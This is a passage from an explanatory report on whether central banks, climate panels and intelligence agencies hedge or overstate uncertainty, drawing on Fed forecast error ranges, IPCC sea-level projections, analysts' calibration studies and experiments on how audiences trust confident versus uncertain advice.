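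Lakdawala explained why in Wake Forest University's account of the research. If a friend says he will pick you up for lunch around noon and arrives at 12:10, you don't mind, but if he had said 12:02, you might be anxious. Similarly, traders who have relied on an exact forecast have to adjust more when it changes. In the researchers' model, this matters outside financial markets because many households own long-term bonds, directly or through pension funds, and spend less when bond prices fall.

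Precision also helps people tell a one-off change in rates from the start of a trend, so Lakdawala and his colleagues don't conclude that the Fed should always say less. A strong reaction doesn't show that traders were wrong, since a precise statement gives them more information to react to. The Fed also chose to give its most explicit guidance when rates were near zero and the economy was weak, and those unusual conditions may explain part of the difference.

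In his August note, Adrian takes a middle position between the guidance of 2020 and Warsh's silence. The views are his own, not IMF policy. He would reserve promises about rates for exceptional times, attach conditions and escape clauses to them, and make clear that the inflation target comes first. In normal times he wants banks to explain how they would respond to events and to publish a few scenarios. A bank might say that it would keep rates high if an oil shock started to push up wages, but could lower them if the shock faded. This tells people a good deal about the bank's thinking without committing it to a date. Too many scenarios would confuse people, though, and committee members may disagree about which is most likely.

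Warsh's Fed has not done this so far. The committee voted unanimously in September to raise rates by a quarter of a point, and voted 10 to 2 in October to hold them at 3.75 to 4%. Sahm, a critic of Warsh's approach, found the best explanation in a speech by John Williams, president of the New York Fed, between the two meetings. Two days after the October decision, Tom Barkin, president of the Richmond Fed, said on the radio that the committee had "signaled a gradual approach" in September. Sahm found no such signal in the September statement, press conference or minutes.

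If Barkin is right, the committee had a view about its likely pace and left it out of everything it published, which comes close to hedging. But he may have been describing his own view, or one that became clear only later, and other officials still made the information public. In November, Raw Story's *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reported that Warsh was also reducing how often the committee votes on rates, and that former insiders feared the consequences.

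### Does the Fed overstate its uncertainty?

The Fed also publishes numbers about its uncertainty, so we can check whether it exaggerates. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) gives the typical size of errors in forecasts that government and private forecasters made each summer from 2006 to 2025. If future errors resemble past ones, and the risks are balanced, the outcome should fall within that distance of the forecast about 70% of the time.

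| Forecast made in summer 2026 | For 2026 | For 2027 | For 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | ± 1.7 points | ± 1.8 | ± 2.2 |
| Unemployment rate | ± 0.9 | ± 1.4 | ± 1.9 |
| Consumer price inflation | ± 1.0 | ± 1.6 | ± 1.4 |
| Short-term interest rates | ± 0.7 | ± 1.8 | ± 2.3 |

In June 2026 the median Fed policymaker put the appropriate interest rate for the end of 2027 at 3.6%. An error range of 1.8 points either way runs from 1.8% to 5.4%. The Fed cautions that this range does not strictly apply to the policymakers' projections, known as dots, because each dot shows the rate a policymaker thinks is appropriate, not the rate they think is most likely. Still, the range shows that the dots are a weak guide to future rates.

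Ranges like these can be too wide for an ordinary year. The Fed calculates them by squaring past errors, averaging the squares and taking the square root, so a few huge errors can widen the range a lot. Suppose forecasters missed by half a point in 18 years and by five points in two others. The method gives a range of about 1.65 points either way, which would have contained the outcome in 90% of the years, not 70%. The period the Fed uses includes the financial crisis and the pandemic. It is also short, which is probably why the inflation range for 2028 is narrower than the one for 2027, even though the later year shouldn't be easier to forecast.

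This is a side effect of a published method, so it is not evidence that anyone at the Fed is exaggerating. Policymakers can say when they think the historical range is wrong. Since late 2007, the Fed has regularly asked them whether the uncertainty of their own projections is higher than, lower than or broadly similar to the average of the past 20 years (Reifschneider and Tulip 2017, *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*). The Fed subtracts the number who say "lower" from the number who say "higher" and divides by the total number of answers, which gives a score from −1 to 1.

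Most policymakers answered "higher" during the financial crisis and the pandemic, and "broadly similar" in the calmer years between. Few have ever answered "lower". Taken literally, these answers are too cautious, because if a few terrible years raise the average, most years should be below it. But a policymaker in 2019 could not have known that a pandemic was coming. If she thought a disaster was as likely as in the past, "broadly similar" was an honest answer.

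In its worst forecasting mistakes, the Fed has understated its uncertainty. In June 2021 the median policymaker expected inflation of 2.1% in 2022 and an interest rate near zero at the end of that year. Inflation was above 5%, and the rate ended the year above 4%. Even the error range of 1.6 points that the Fed now gives for forecasts a year ahead would have put the upper limit for inflation at only 3.7%.

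The dots can also make policymakers look more certain than they are. In the June 2024 projections (Federal Reserve, 2024), all 19 policymakers put the right rate for the end of that year between about 4.9% and 5.4%. The Fed then cut rates faster than any of them had projected, ending the year at about 4.4%. A reader could easily have mistaken the spread of the dots, which showed only how much the policymakers' best guesses differed, for the range of likely outcomes. Warsh said in June 2026 that his colleagues' forecasts were only more likely than their other scenarios. For example, a policymaker who sees three possible paths, with chances of 40%, 30% and 30%, will submit the first, although she thinks it will probably be wrong.

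The Fed's numbers show little sign that it overstates its uncertainty about the economy, and its forecasts have sometimes implied too much certainty. Its silence about its own plans is harder to judge without knowing what officials say to one another in private. Under the current five-year schedule, the Fed will not publish the transcripts of its 2026 meetings until the early 2030s, and Warsh has included transcripts among the practices under review.

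## Do scientific panels and intelligence agencies understate what they know?

A central bank can decline to discuss its plans, but the IPCC and the intelligence agencies have less room for silence because governments set them up to explain what is happening and what will probably happen next. Both describe their uncertainty with words from official lists, and both can expect political attacks if they get something wrong. Critics accuse climate scientists of both exaggerating and playing down the danger, and intelligence agencies of both missing threats and imagining them.

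### Two scales for one finding

The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, published in 2013, used both of the panel's scales, for likelihood and for confidence, to describe climate sensitivity, which is roughly the warming that would eventually follow if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. It rated a value between 1.5 and 4.5 °C "likely" (at least 66%) with high confidence, and a value above 6 °C "very unlikely" (at most 10%) with only medium confidence. The report therefore judged very high warming improbable, but new evidence could still change that estimate.

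Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted 3,191 confidence and likelihood labels in the IPCC's 2013 report on the physical science. In the summary for policymakers, which government representatives approve line by line, 59% of the confidence labels were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood labels were only "likely" or "unlikely". The strongest labels on either scale made up at most 8% of the total in any part of the report. They found this tone remarkably conservative, given how strongly climate scientists agree that people are changing the climate.

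The count does not show that the IPCC understated what it knew, because it leaves out the most secure findings, which IPCC reports state as facts without a label. For example, the 2013 report called it "certain" that the Earth's surface had warmed since the late 19th century. It also stated as fact that the climate system had been taking up extra energy, then graded ten separate influences on it. Four, including carbon dioxide, got high or very high confidence and six got medium or low, so counting the labels would suggest mostly doubt, even though the report stated the main conclusion as fact.

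Herrando-Pérez and colleagues offer three explanations for the panel's cautious tone: its rules, the complexity of the climate, and "seepage", in which attacks by climate sceptics make scientists more careful. Only seepage would be strategic hedging, and counting words can't distinguish it from the other two. The panel has also overstated its confidence. Its 2007 assessment said the Himalayan glaciers were "very likely" to disappear by 2035, a date about three centuries too early.

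### The side of least drama

A better test compares the panel's projections with what happened. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) reviews several such comparisons and concludes that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", meaning that they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected that sea level would rise by an average of less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Summer sea ice in the Arctic also shrank much faster than in any of the models behind the panel's 2007 assessment. The panel's projections left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

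Other projections were accurate or too high. The panel's first report, in 1990, projected faster warming than occurred, and the sea rose less than its middle projection. The next three reports, taken together, were about right on temperature. The panel's claims about hurricanes were slightly stronger than those of a later group of ten experts with a wide range of views. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge the over-predictions but consider them less common than under-predictions, and they acknowledge that the comparisons cover only a small part of what climate scientists have projected. Several of the misses are also connected. A warmer ocean expands and melting ice sheets add water, so an error about either one also causes an error in projected sea level.

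Even a consistent lean toward mild projections would not prove hedging, because scientists may believe the mild projections. Brysse and colleagues prefer a similar explanation. They point out that many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs, though no industry or political party was pressing them to. One palaeontologist wrote that his colleagues would favour whichever explanation satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". In the same way, a scientist who distrusts dramatic results may sincerely expect a small rise in sea level.

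Some of Brysse and colleagues' evidence concerns reputation. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. A *Washington Times* editorial accused the agency of crying wolf, and an unnamed NASA spokesman said it would not issue another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for being too calm. If false alarms harm scientists' reputations more than missed dangers do, scientists have the same reason to understate danger as a river forecaster whose town punishes unnecessary evacuations.

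Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested in an interview with the researchers that the panel's reports were often less dire than climate scientists' own best guesses, because the scientists feared that people would stop listening if they cried wolf too often. This is a direct claim of strategic hedging, but it is one scientist's impression of what others believed.

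### What scientists told Hansen in private

James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, had made a similar charge in 2007. *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* describes how he was questioned in a lawsuit over California's car-emission rules. He had said that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The car makers' lawyer asked him to name a glaciologist who agreed with him publicly, and he couldn't immediately think of one, even though glaciologists had sounded deeply concerned in conversations and emails.

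His best evidence came from a scientific meeting in the late 1980s, shortly after he had told Congress that human-made warming had begun. Participants told a journalist that most of them would say in a secret ballot that the warming was probably there, but they were bothered that he had told Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". Their private beliefs clearly differed from their public statements, though on whether warming had started, not on how far the sea would rise.

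Hansen also saw a financial reason for caution. After he published a paper on the effects of fossil fuels in 1981, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group's research and criticized that paper in particular. He believed that scientists who played down the danger generally did better at getting grants. But he admitted he could not see how to prove that reticence was affecting what scientists said about ice sheets.

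### The ice left out of the forecast

The panel's 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The panel acknowledged that this range left out any future acceleration in the flow of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets. It had seen new observations of Antarctic ice changing much faster than the models allowed. According to Brysse and colleagues, the panel could have used the models anyway with a warning, published rough estimates from simpler methods, or presented its figures as a probable minimum. Instead it assumed that the ice would keep flowing at about its current rate.

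One of the authors, the glaciologist Richard Alley, defended the decision. Many people had wanted the panel to extrapolate, he said, but "we don't know enough to give an answer". Others told the researchers that the decision was the best judgement possible at the time. Hansen's own estimate was the kind of extrapolation they were trying to avoid. He supposed that the ice sheets would add one centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that this contribution would double every decade. By 2095 the total would be about five metres. He conceded that he couldn't prove the ten-year doubling, on which nearly all of the five metres depends.

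The panel may have been sincere in leaving out the ice, but the decision made the danger look smaller. The new figures were lower than those of 2001, so journalists reported that the panel had reduced its forecast. Its doubts about the ice should have widened the published range, but leaving the ice out made the range narrower than the panel's real uncertainty.

*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) estimated the missing part from ice-sheet experts' answers, weighted using co-author Roger Cooke's method. It found that in a world 5 °C warmer than before industrialisation, there was at least a one-in-twenty chance that the sea would rise by more than two metres by 2100. The upper figure in the panel's 2013 report was just under a metre.

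The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the panel's was the top of a "likely" range, which can leave about one chance in six of a higher outcome. If the panel's uncertainty followed a bell-shaped curve centred on about 0.75 metres, its one-in-twenty figure would have been roughly 1.15 metres. So the choice of percentile explains only a small part of the gap. The rest could come from a hotter scenario, six more years of research, or experts' willingness to put numbers on processes that the panel would not quantify. No one in the elicitation was asked the same question both in public and in private, so it can't show that anyone had been hedging.

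It does show what readers miss when a panel publishes only its likely range. Willy Aspinall, another of the researchers, warned in a University of Bristol announcement that considering only this range could mislead people about the true risks.

The panel has since changed its practice. Its Sixth Assessment Report gives a likely range of 0.55 to 0.90 metres of sea level rise for a high-emissions scenario, counting only processes that could be modelled with medium confidence. It also includes a low-likelihood, high-impact projection for a still higher emissions path. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* gives the upper figure of that projection as 1.61 metres. The panel could publish such a frightening number because it had a separate scale for marking the evidence as weak. Fear of political attack was probably not the only reason the 2007 report left the ice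 out, since the panel had the same reason to fear attack when it wrote the later report.

### Caution from consensus

The panel's need for agreement could also produce mild projections, even if no member fears for her reputation. Brysse and colleagues accept that consensus tends to hide extreme views, but argue that it hides the dramatic ones more. This can happen even under a rule that treats high and low estimates alike. Suppose five scientists expect the sea to rise by 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 2 metres. A panel that drops the highest and lowest estimates will publish a range of 0.6 to 0.8 metres, although the average of all five is 0.92. The highest estimate is much further from the middle than the lowest, so dropping both makes the forecast milder.

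The climate panel has underestimated sea level rise but not climate change in general, so outcomes only partly support the claim that it understates what it knows. Comparisons of private and public statements provide good evidence that scientists were reluctant to speak out in the 1980s, but only second-hand evidence that they wrote milder assessments than they believed. None of these studies varied only the conditions under which scientists answered, for example by questioning them with and without anonymity, so it is unknown how much of the remaining caution was strategic.

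### Kent's odds table

Intelligence analysts had a version of this problem before the IPCC existed. In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies concluded that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst who had worked on the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the wording the same question, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

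In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent describes how he and a colleague tried to tie words for likelihood to numbers. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%. "Possible" would be reserved for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and analysts could not strengthen it with words like "serious".

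Some colleagues laughed at Kent's idea, and others, whom he called "poets", fought it. They argued that his table gave language a false precision, and that many readers would miss the exact meaning anyway. These objections were sincere, but Kent also suspected another motive. When an estimate was difficult, he wrote, analysts, himself included, looked "consciously or subconsciously" for a phrase that had a definite meaning but freed them from responsibility for it. This is an insider's admission of strategic hedging, although the ambiguity of the 1951 phrase seems to have been accidental, since the board members had not noticed that they disagreed about its meaning.

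Kent also described pressure in the other direction. When analysts said something was impossible to estimate, officials would not accept it. They asked what the analysts were paid for, or threatened to get an answer from people who knew less. The analysts then usually supplied the figures with long warnings.

Kent's campaign had got nowhere by 1964, but US agencies adopted lists of probability words after the intelligence reforms of 2005. A CIA officer who uses the pen name Charles Heard describes the change in a review of *War and Chance*, a book by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (Heard, 2019). Heard mentions a worry that analysts might never admit aloud, that exact numbers make it easier for policymakers to blame them. Friedman answers that after intelligence failures, analysts have been blamed for not taking uncertainty seriously as often as for being too specific.

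### Accurate but too timid

Analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts in internal drafts, as Kent had wanted, then removed the numbers from the finished reports. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) checked 1,514 of these forecasts, which 15 analysts had made between 2005 and 2011.

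The forecasts were very good. The analysts put the probability on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. But their probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points on average, mainly because they were too close to 50%. Raising the odds to the power of 2.2 corrected this best, turning a stated 75% into 92% and reducing the average error to about 4 points. For the superforecasters mentioned earlier, the best power was only 1.72.

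Some of this timidity could have innocent causes. The unit's scale had no step between 90% and 100%, so an analyst who believed 96% had to choose between saying 90% and claiming certainty. The scale can't explain why forecasts of 75% should have been around 90%. Managers and other experts also contributed to each forecast, so they may have been too timid for the same reason as the superforecasters' median. In the magazine Policy Options, the researchers wrote that the underconfidence was unsurprising because it is difficult to be overconfident when you are usually right.

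Other results suggest that the analysts feared the consequences of a mistake. The typical (median) forecast was underconfident by 7.1 points on questions that mattered more to policymakers, and by 4.4 points on less important ones. On harder questions it was underconfident by 10.6 points, although people usually become overconfident when questions get harder. Mandel and Barnes point out that analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers, while the experts in Tetlock's study were anonymous. But analysts who only wanted to play safe would have given many forecasts near 50%, and these analysts gave very few between 40% and 60%. The researchers concluded that the unit had a norm of being informative without overstating, which could be strategic, sincere or both.

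Hedging is easiest in vague language, which the study mostly could not test. The unit gave no number to about 16% of its forecasts because they used words such as "could" and "might", and about a fifth of the numbered forecasts were too imprecise to score. When the researchers counted every "could" and "might" as 50%, the Brier score rose only to 0.097, which is still good. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them. These were also accurate and underconfident, and easy topics did not seem to be the reason.

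### Officials answering for themselves

Friedman has since found the opposite in a much larger group. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), he analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were attending four defence colleges, and each estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

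Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. On the log-odds scale, these results imply a slope of about 0.24, compared with 2.2 for the Canadian correction and 1 for perfect calibration. The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, and most of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything, which scores 0.25. All nineteen groups that took the survey were overconfident, and 96% of the participants whose scores Friedman calculated would have scored better by being less certain about every answer.

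The officials who answered with the US intelligence community's official terms instead of numbers were no more careful. The statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Officials also tended to believe whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked half of one group how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and asked the other half the reverse. The two average probabilities should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%.

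Two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the officials' average Brier score from 0.291 to 0.274, almost entirely by making them more cautious. A warning might have had the same effect if they had privately been less sure than they said. But they had little reason to exaggerate their certainty, since the survey's purpose was to give them private feedback on their biases.

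These results may be compatible with the Canadian ones, because Friedman tested quick personal judgements and Mandel and Barnes tested finished work. The officials answered whatever the survey asked, often outside their own field. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they had studied for years, chose which forecasts to make, and had managers who could challenge them. A review process that makes everyone more cautious would improve the work of people as overconfident as Friedman's officials, but might make experts whose confidence is already justified too timid.

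Institutional review doesn't always have this effect. Friedman cites an analysis by Nicholas Miller of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates. The judgements were quite overconfident at first and became more accurate over time. Another study, of 99 forecasts by US analysts, found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. In 2002 US analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, despite evidence that the tubes were for conventional rockets, as they turned out to be.

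The Canadian unit therefore passes the test of outcomes, but intelligence agencies in general do not. Kent's account is the best evidence of a difference between private views and published wording, but it is only one analyst's memory of one agency. Friedman's survey can't replace the missing test of conditions, because it used different people and different questions from the Canadian study. An agency could run that test with little extra work by having each analyst record a private probability before a manager sees the draft, then comparing it with the approved forecast and the outcome.

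## Does hedging protect a reputation, and what do listeners hear?

An analyst who softens a forecast to protect herself assumes that readers forgive a cautious mistake more easily than a confident one. Psychologists have tested this assumption by giving people advice, varying how sure the adviser sounds, and measuring how much people trust or follow it. Participants can't see what the adviser privately believes, so they respond to a self-protective hedge as they would to sincere doubt in the same words.

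### Confidence wins until the errors show

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. The advisers were right equally often, but one gave more extreme probabilities than this record justified. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. In the third, an adviser's confidence also affected how many correct calls students thought the adviser had made. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) reports that two-thirds would rather have hired the overconfident adviser.

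A single mistake can reverse the preference for confident speakers. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), people judged two witnesses to a car accident. According to the British Psychological Society's description, they believed the confident witness more at first, but found the unconfident one more credible after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day.

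Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that the two results differed because errors were easier to see in one study than in the other. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with prizes for accuracy. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen full-length pictures, then gave a ten-pound range for each weight. The adviser was about 95% sure each time for some participants and about 30% sure for others, and was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all five. Participants learned the true weight after each photograph, and afterwards rated the adviser's credibility on a five-point scale. A second experiment repeated this with 120 people.

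| Adviser | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sure and right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Unsure and right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Unsure and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Sure and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

In the first experiment, sounding sure raised an accurate adviser's rating by 0.33 points and lowered an inaccurate adviser's by 0.61. An adviser who cares only about this rating, and expects to be either right throughout or wrong throughout, should therefore sound sure only if she thinks she has more than a 65% chance of being right. In the second experiment the gain was only 0.14, small enough to be chance, and the same calculation gives 81%. So these audiences did penalize confident errors more than they rewarded confident accuracy, which is why the football pundit hedges, but the imbalance was fairly mild.

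Participants rated the confident but wrong adviser lowest, yet they did not follow her estimates significantly less than those of an equally wrong adviser who was unsure.

Sounding sure gave advisers more influence over another 131 participants, who never learned whether their adviser had been right. On average, they moved 93% of the way from their own estimate to a sure adviser's, but only 60% of the way to an unsure one's. A third group could give up a lottery ticket to find out how accurate the adviser was. Of those with an unsure adviser, 53% did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a sure one. An expert who hedges may therefore lose influence and also attract more checking.

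Visible errors may do little harm to people who express confidence through their manner. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) studied how people react to overconfident candidates. Those who had shown their confidence nonverbally "remained the most trusted and desirable choice" even after participants learned that they had been overconfident, Nathan Meikle said in Mendoza College of Business' *Research* (2018). Like a pundit's "could well", a confident posture can't be checked against an outcome.

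Listeners also differ in how they interpret confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people a short test of questions whose obvious answer is wrong. People who did badly took high confidence as a sign of expertise. People who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation itself seemed predictable. This doesn't fit easily with Price and Stone's third experiment, in which people who enjoy thinking liked the overconfident adviser more. But enjoying thinking is different from catching trick questions, which Palmeira and Heath measured and which is closer to spotting a bad adviser.

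Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one forecast to the next, even if it was lower on average. So a forecaster who protects herself by saying 60% about everything may look less expert than one who says 55% about some events and 90% about others.

### Doubt about the event and doubt about oneself

The older experiments left open whether people disliked uncertain advice or unimpressive advisers. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants forecast an uncertain event after receiving advice, then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not rate advisers lower for giving a range, stating a probability or saying that one outcome was "more likely" than another. When choosing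 between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice than the one who claimed certainty. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* describes one exception, which is that people liked confident-sounding advisers less when those advisers qualified their advice with "probably".

An adviser can say confidently that an event has a 70% chance of happening, but expressing doubt about her own competence seems to hurt her reputation.

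People may like uncertain advice and still not act on it, so the same researchers then measured what people did. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...*, ran 12 studies in which 17,615 participants could earn money for accurate predictions. In a typical study, football fans predicted the total points in an upcoming game and then saw a statistical model's prediction of 45. Half of them also read that, according to the model, the total had a 75% chance of falling between 30 and 60. Each fan then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's.

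In the ten studies about sport, people were about three percentage points more likely to choose the adviser's prediction when it came with a range. The effect was statistically significant in only five studies but positive in nine. It did not depend on whether participants had seen the adviser's record or on whether the advice was any good, and a range made even random advice more persuasive.

These findings don't justify padding a range. The ranges in these studies came from past results, betting odds and survey data, so they were about as wide as they should have been, and they always came with a best guess. Listeners get more information when a forecaster adds an honest range and less when she hedges.

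### What a caveat does to trust

Official statisticians and scientific panels have a longer relationship with their audience, and they worry that admitting doubt will damage it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this with short news-style texts, one of which said that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Some readers saw only that figure. Others also saw either a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 or a statement that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

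Across four online experiments with 4,249 participants, giving a range around a number lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small drop, while a sentence saying only that the number was uncertain lowered it by 0.55. The range did not measurably change trust in the people behind the number, but the sentence lowered it by 0.21. The researchers point out that losing some trust in the number is reasonable for readers who had assumed it was exact. The sentence lowered trust more and told readers less, since they could not know whether the figure might be wrong by a thousand people or by a million.

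The researchers then repeated the test with 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article. Some read that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They noticed the uncertainty, but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. These readers already trusted the statisticians highly, at 5.3 out of 7, so the result may not hold for an institution that people distrust. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues later surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics for *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). A range again lowered trust in the number slightly but did not change trust in its source.

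Readers interpret uncertainty differently, which averages can obscure. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* covers studies in which 25 to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20% took it as the opposite. Reactions may also differ by country. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports parallel randomised trials in which adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary lowered trust in Norway, but the drop in the United States was much smaller and not statistically significant.

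Van der Bles and colleagues found that words such as "estimated" and "around" had no effect on how certain readers thought a number was. A statistician who writes "an estimated 116,000" can later point to that word in her defence, even though it didn't make the number seem any less certain to her readers. Readers who saw a range twice as wide as the real one also did not find the number noticeably less certain. They had no other range to compare it with, and other studies have found that people prefer narrow ranges to wide ones. But an institution that publishes the only range may lose very little trust by making it too wide.

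Many scientists fear opponents who use a caveat against them more than they fear ordinary readers. The experiments test this fear only in part. In one about immigration figures, people who disliked immigration trusted the numbers less to begin with, but stating the uncertainty did not lower their trust more than anyone else's. The participants did not read a hostile editorial quoting the caveat, as someone following the 1992 ozone dispute might have.

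A little evidence also addresses the fear of crying wolf. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review, describes a Canadian study in which people read that experts were uncertain about a fictitious micro-organism in tap water. Participants trusted the government marginally more when it called the micro-organism a potential risk and recommended precautions.

### When the unlikely happens

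Most of these studies measured trust before anyone knew the outcome. A forecaster who hedges is usually thinking about what will happen afterwards.

Weather research is reassuring for forecasters who state probabilities. In Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, participants played the manager of a road company, deciding whether to pay for salt before a cold night. Those who also saw the uncertainty in the temperature forecast made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only the expected temperature. Forecast errors also affected them less, since someone who has read that there is a 30% chance of ice is less surprised to find it in the morning.

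Saying "unlikely" protects a forecaster's reputation less than giving a number. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark had 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast about whether lava would reach 3.5 kilometres. One group read that this was "unlikely", another that it had a "20% likelihood", and two more saw both phrases, in one order or the other. The lava then went further than 3.5 kilometres. The volcanologist lost credibility in every group, most after "unlikely" and least after "20% likelihood". The wording accounted for about 8% of the variation in lost credibility. Participants also judged the forecast less correct when it had used the word, though "unlikely" and 20% were meant to express the same belief.

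A volcanologist who wrote "unlikely (20% likelihood)" lost significantly more credibility than one who gave only the number. Across three experiments, Jenkins and colleagues found that numbers preserved credibility best, whether they were single figures or ranges.

But Jenkins and colleagues tested only the bad outcome. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, got the same result when a low-probability event happened, but when it did not, the forecaster who used words came out ahead. For high-probability forecasts, the wording made no difference. An event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times in five, so a forecaster who says "unlikely" will usually gain from it and occasionally suffer a larger loss. "Unlikely" is therefore bolder than "20%", and a poor choice for anyone who wants protection. Collins and Mandel also found that words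 convey a recommendation more clearly than numbers do. To a mayor, "unlikely" sounds like advice not to evacuate, and she may blame the volcanologist for it if lava reaches the town.

### What listeners hear

Readers may hear more doubt than the author meant to express. In 2014 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues published tests of the climate panel's likelihood terms on members of the public in 24 countries. Readers consistently took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range next to the word brought their answers closer to the official meaning. If authors who are 97% sure of a claim write "likely", the word already understates their confidence, and readers then take it to mean something weaker still.

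Other experiments have found the opposite mistake. Jenkins and colleagues describe studies in which people saw a chart of possible outcomes and completed a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". Participants tended to choose a distance beyond anything on the chart, as if "unlikely" meant impossible. People choose a moderate number when they have to translate "unlikely" into one, but when they imagine an unlikely flood, they think of one that never happens. Their anger when an "unlikely" event occurs suggests that they often remember the word as meaning "impossible".

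Listeners also combine verbal forecasts differently from numerical ones. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2019), in *Combining probability forecasts*, found that people who hear two advisers each say 60% tend to settle on about 60%, while people who hear "likely" twice conclude that the event is very likely. Becoming more confident with each adviser makes sense if the advisers have different evidence, but not if they have all read the same report. So when ten experts use the same cautious word, the public may become more certain than any of them.

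Exact numbers can mislead people too. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes compared people who saw a candidate's chance of winning with people who saw the candidate's expected share of the vote. Seeing the chance of winning made people more certain of the result, confused many of them, and reduced voting in the experiments. In September 2020, for example, *The Economist* gave Biden an 87% chance of winning but expected him to get only 54% of the vote, so a reader who mistook the first number for the second would expect a landslide.

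Silver disputes that probabilities were to blame. He has argued that journalists in 2016 ignored them, treating Clinton's victory as close to certain when his own forecast gave Trump nearly a 30% chance. Both arguments can be right, because a 71% chance is more accurate than a headline saying Clinton will win, but may still sound safer to a casual reader than a narrow lead in the vote.

A well-meaning forecaster who tries to correct for these misreadings can't know which one a given reader will make, and she would mislead a careful reader who makes neither. If readers exaggerate win probabilities, she could shade hers toward 50%, much as Gáti and Handlan's central bank is vague so that the public ends up with the right impression. If they also pull "very likely" toward the middle, she would have to choose words stronger than her actual belief.

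### Who gains from a hedge, and who pays for it

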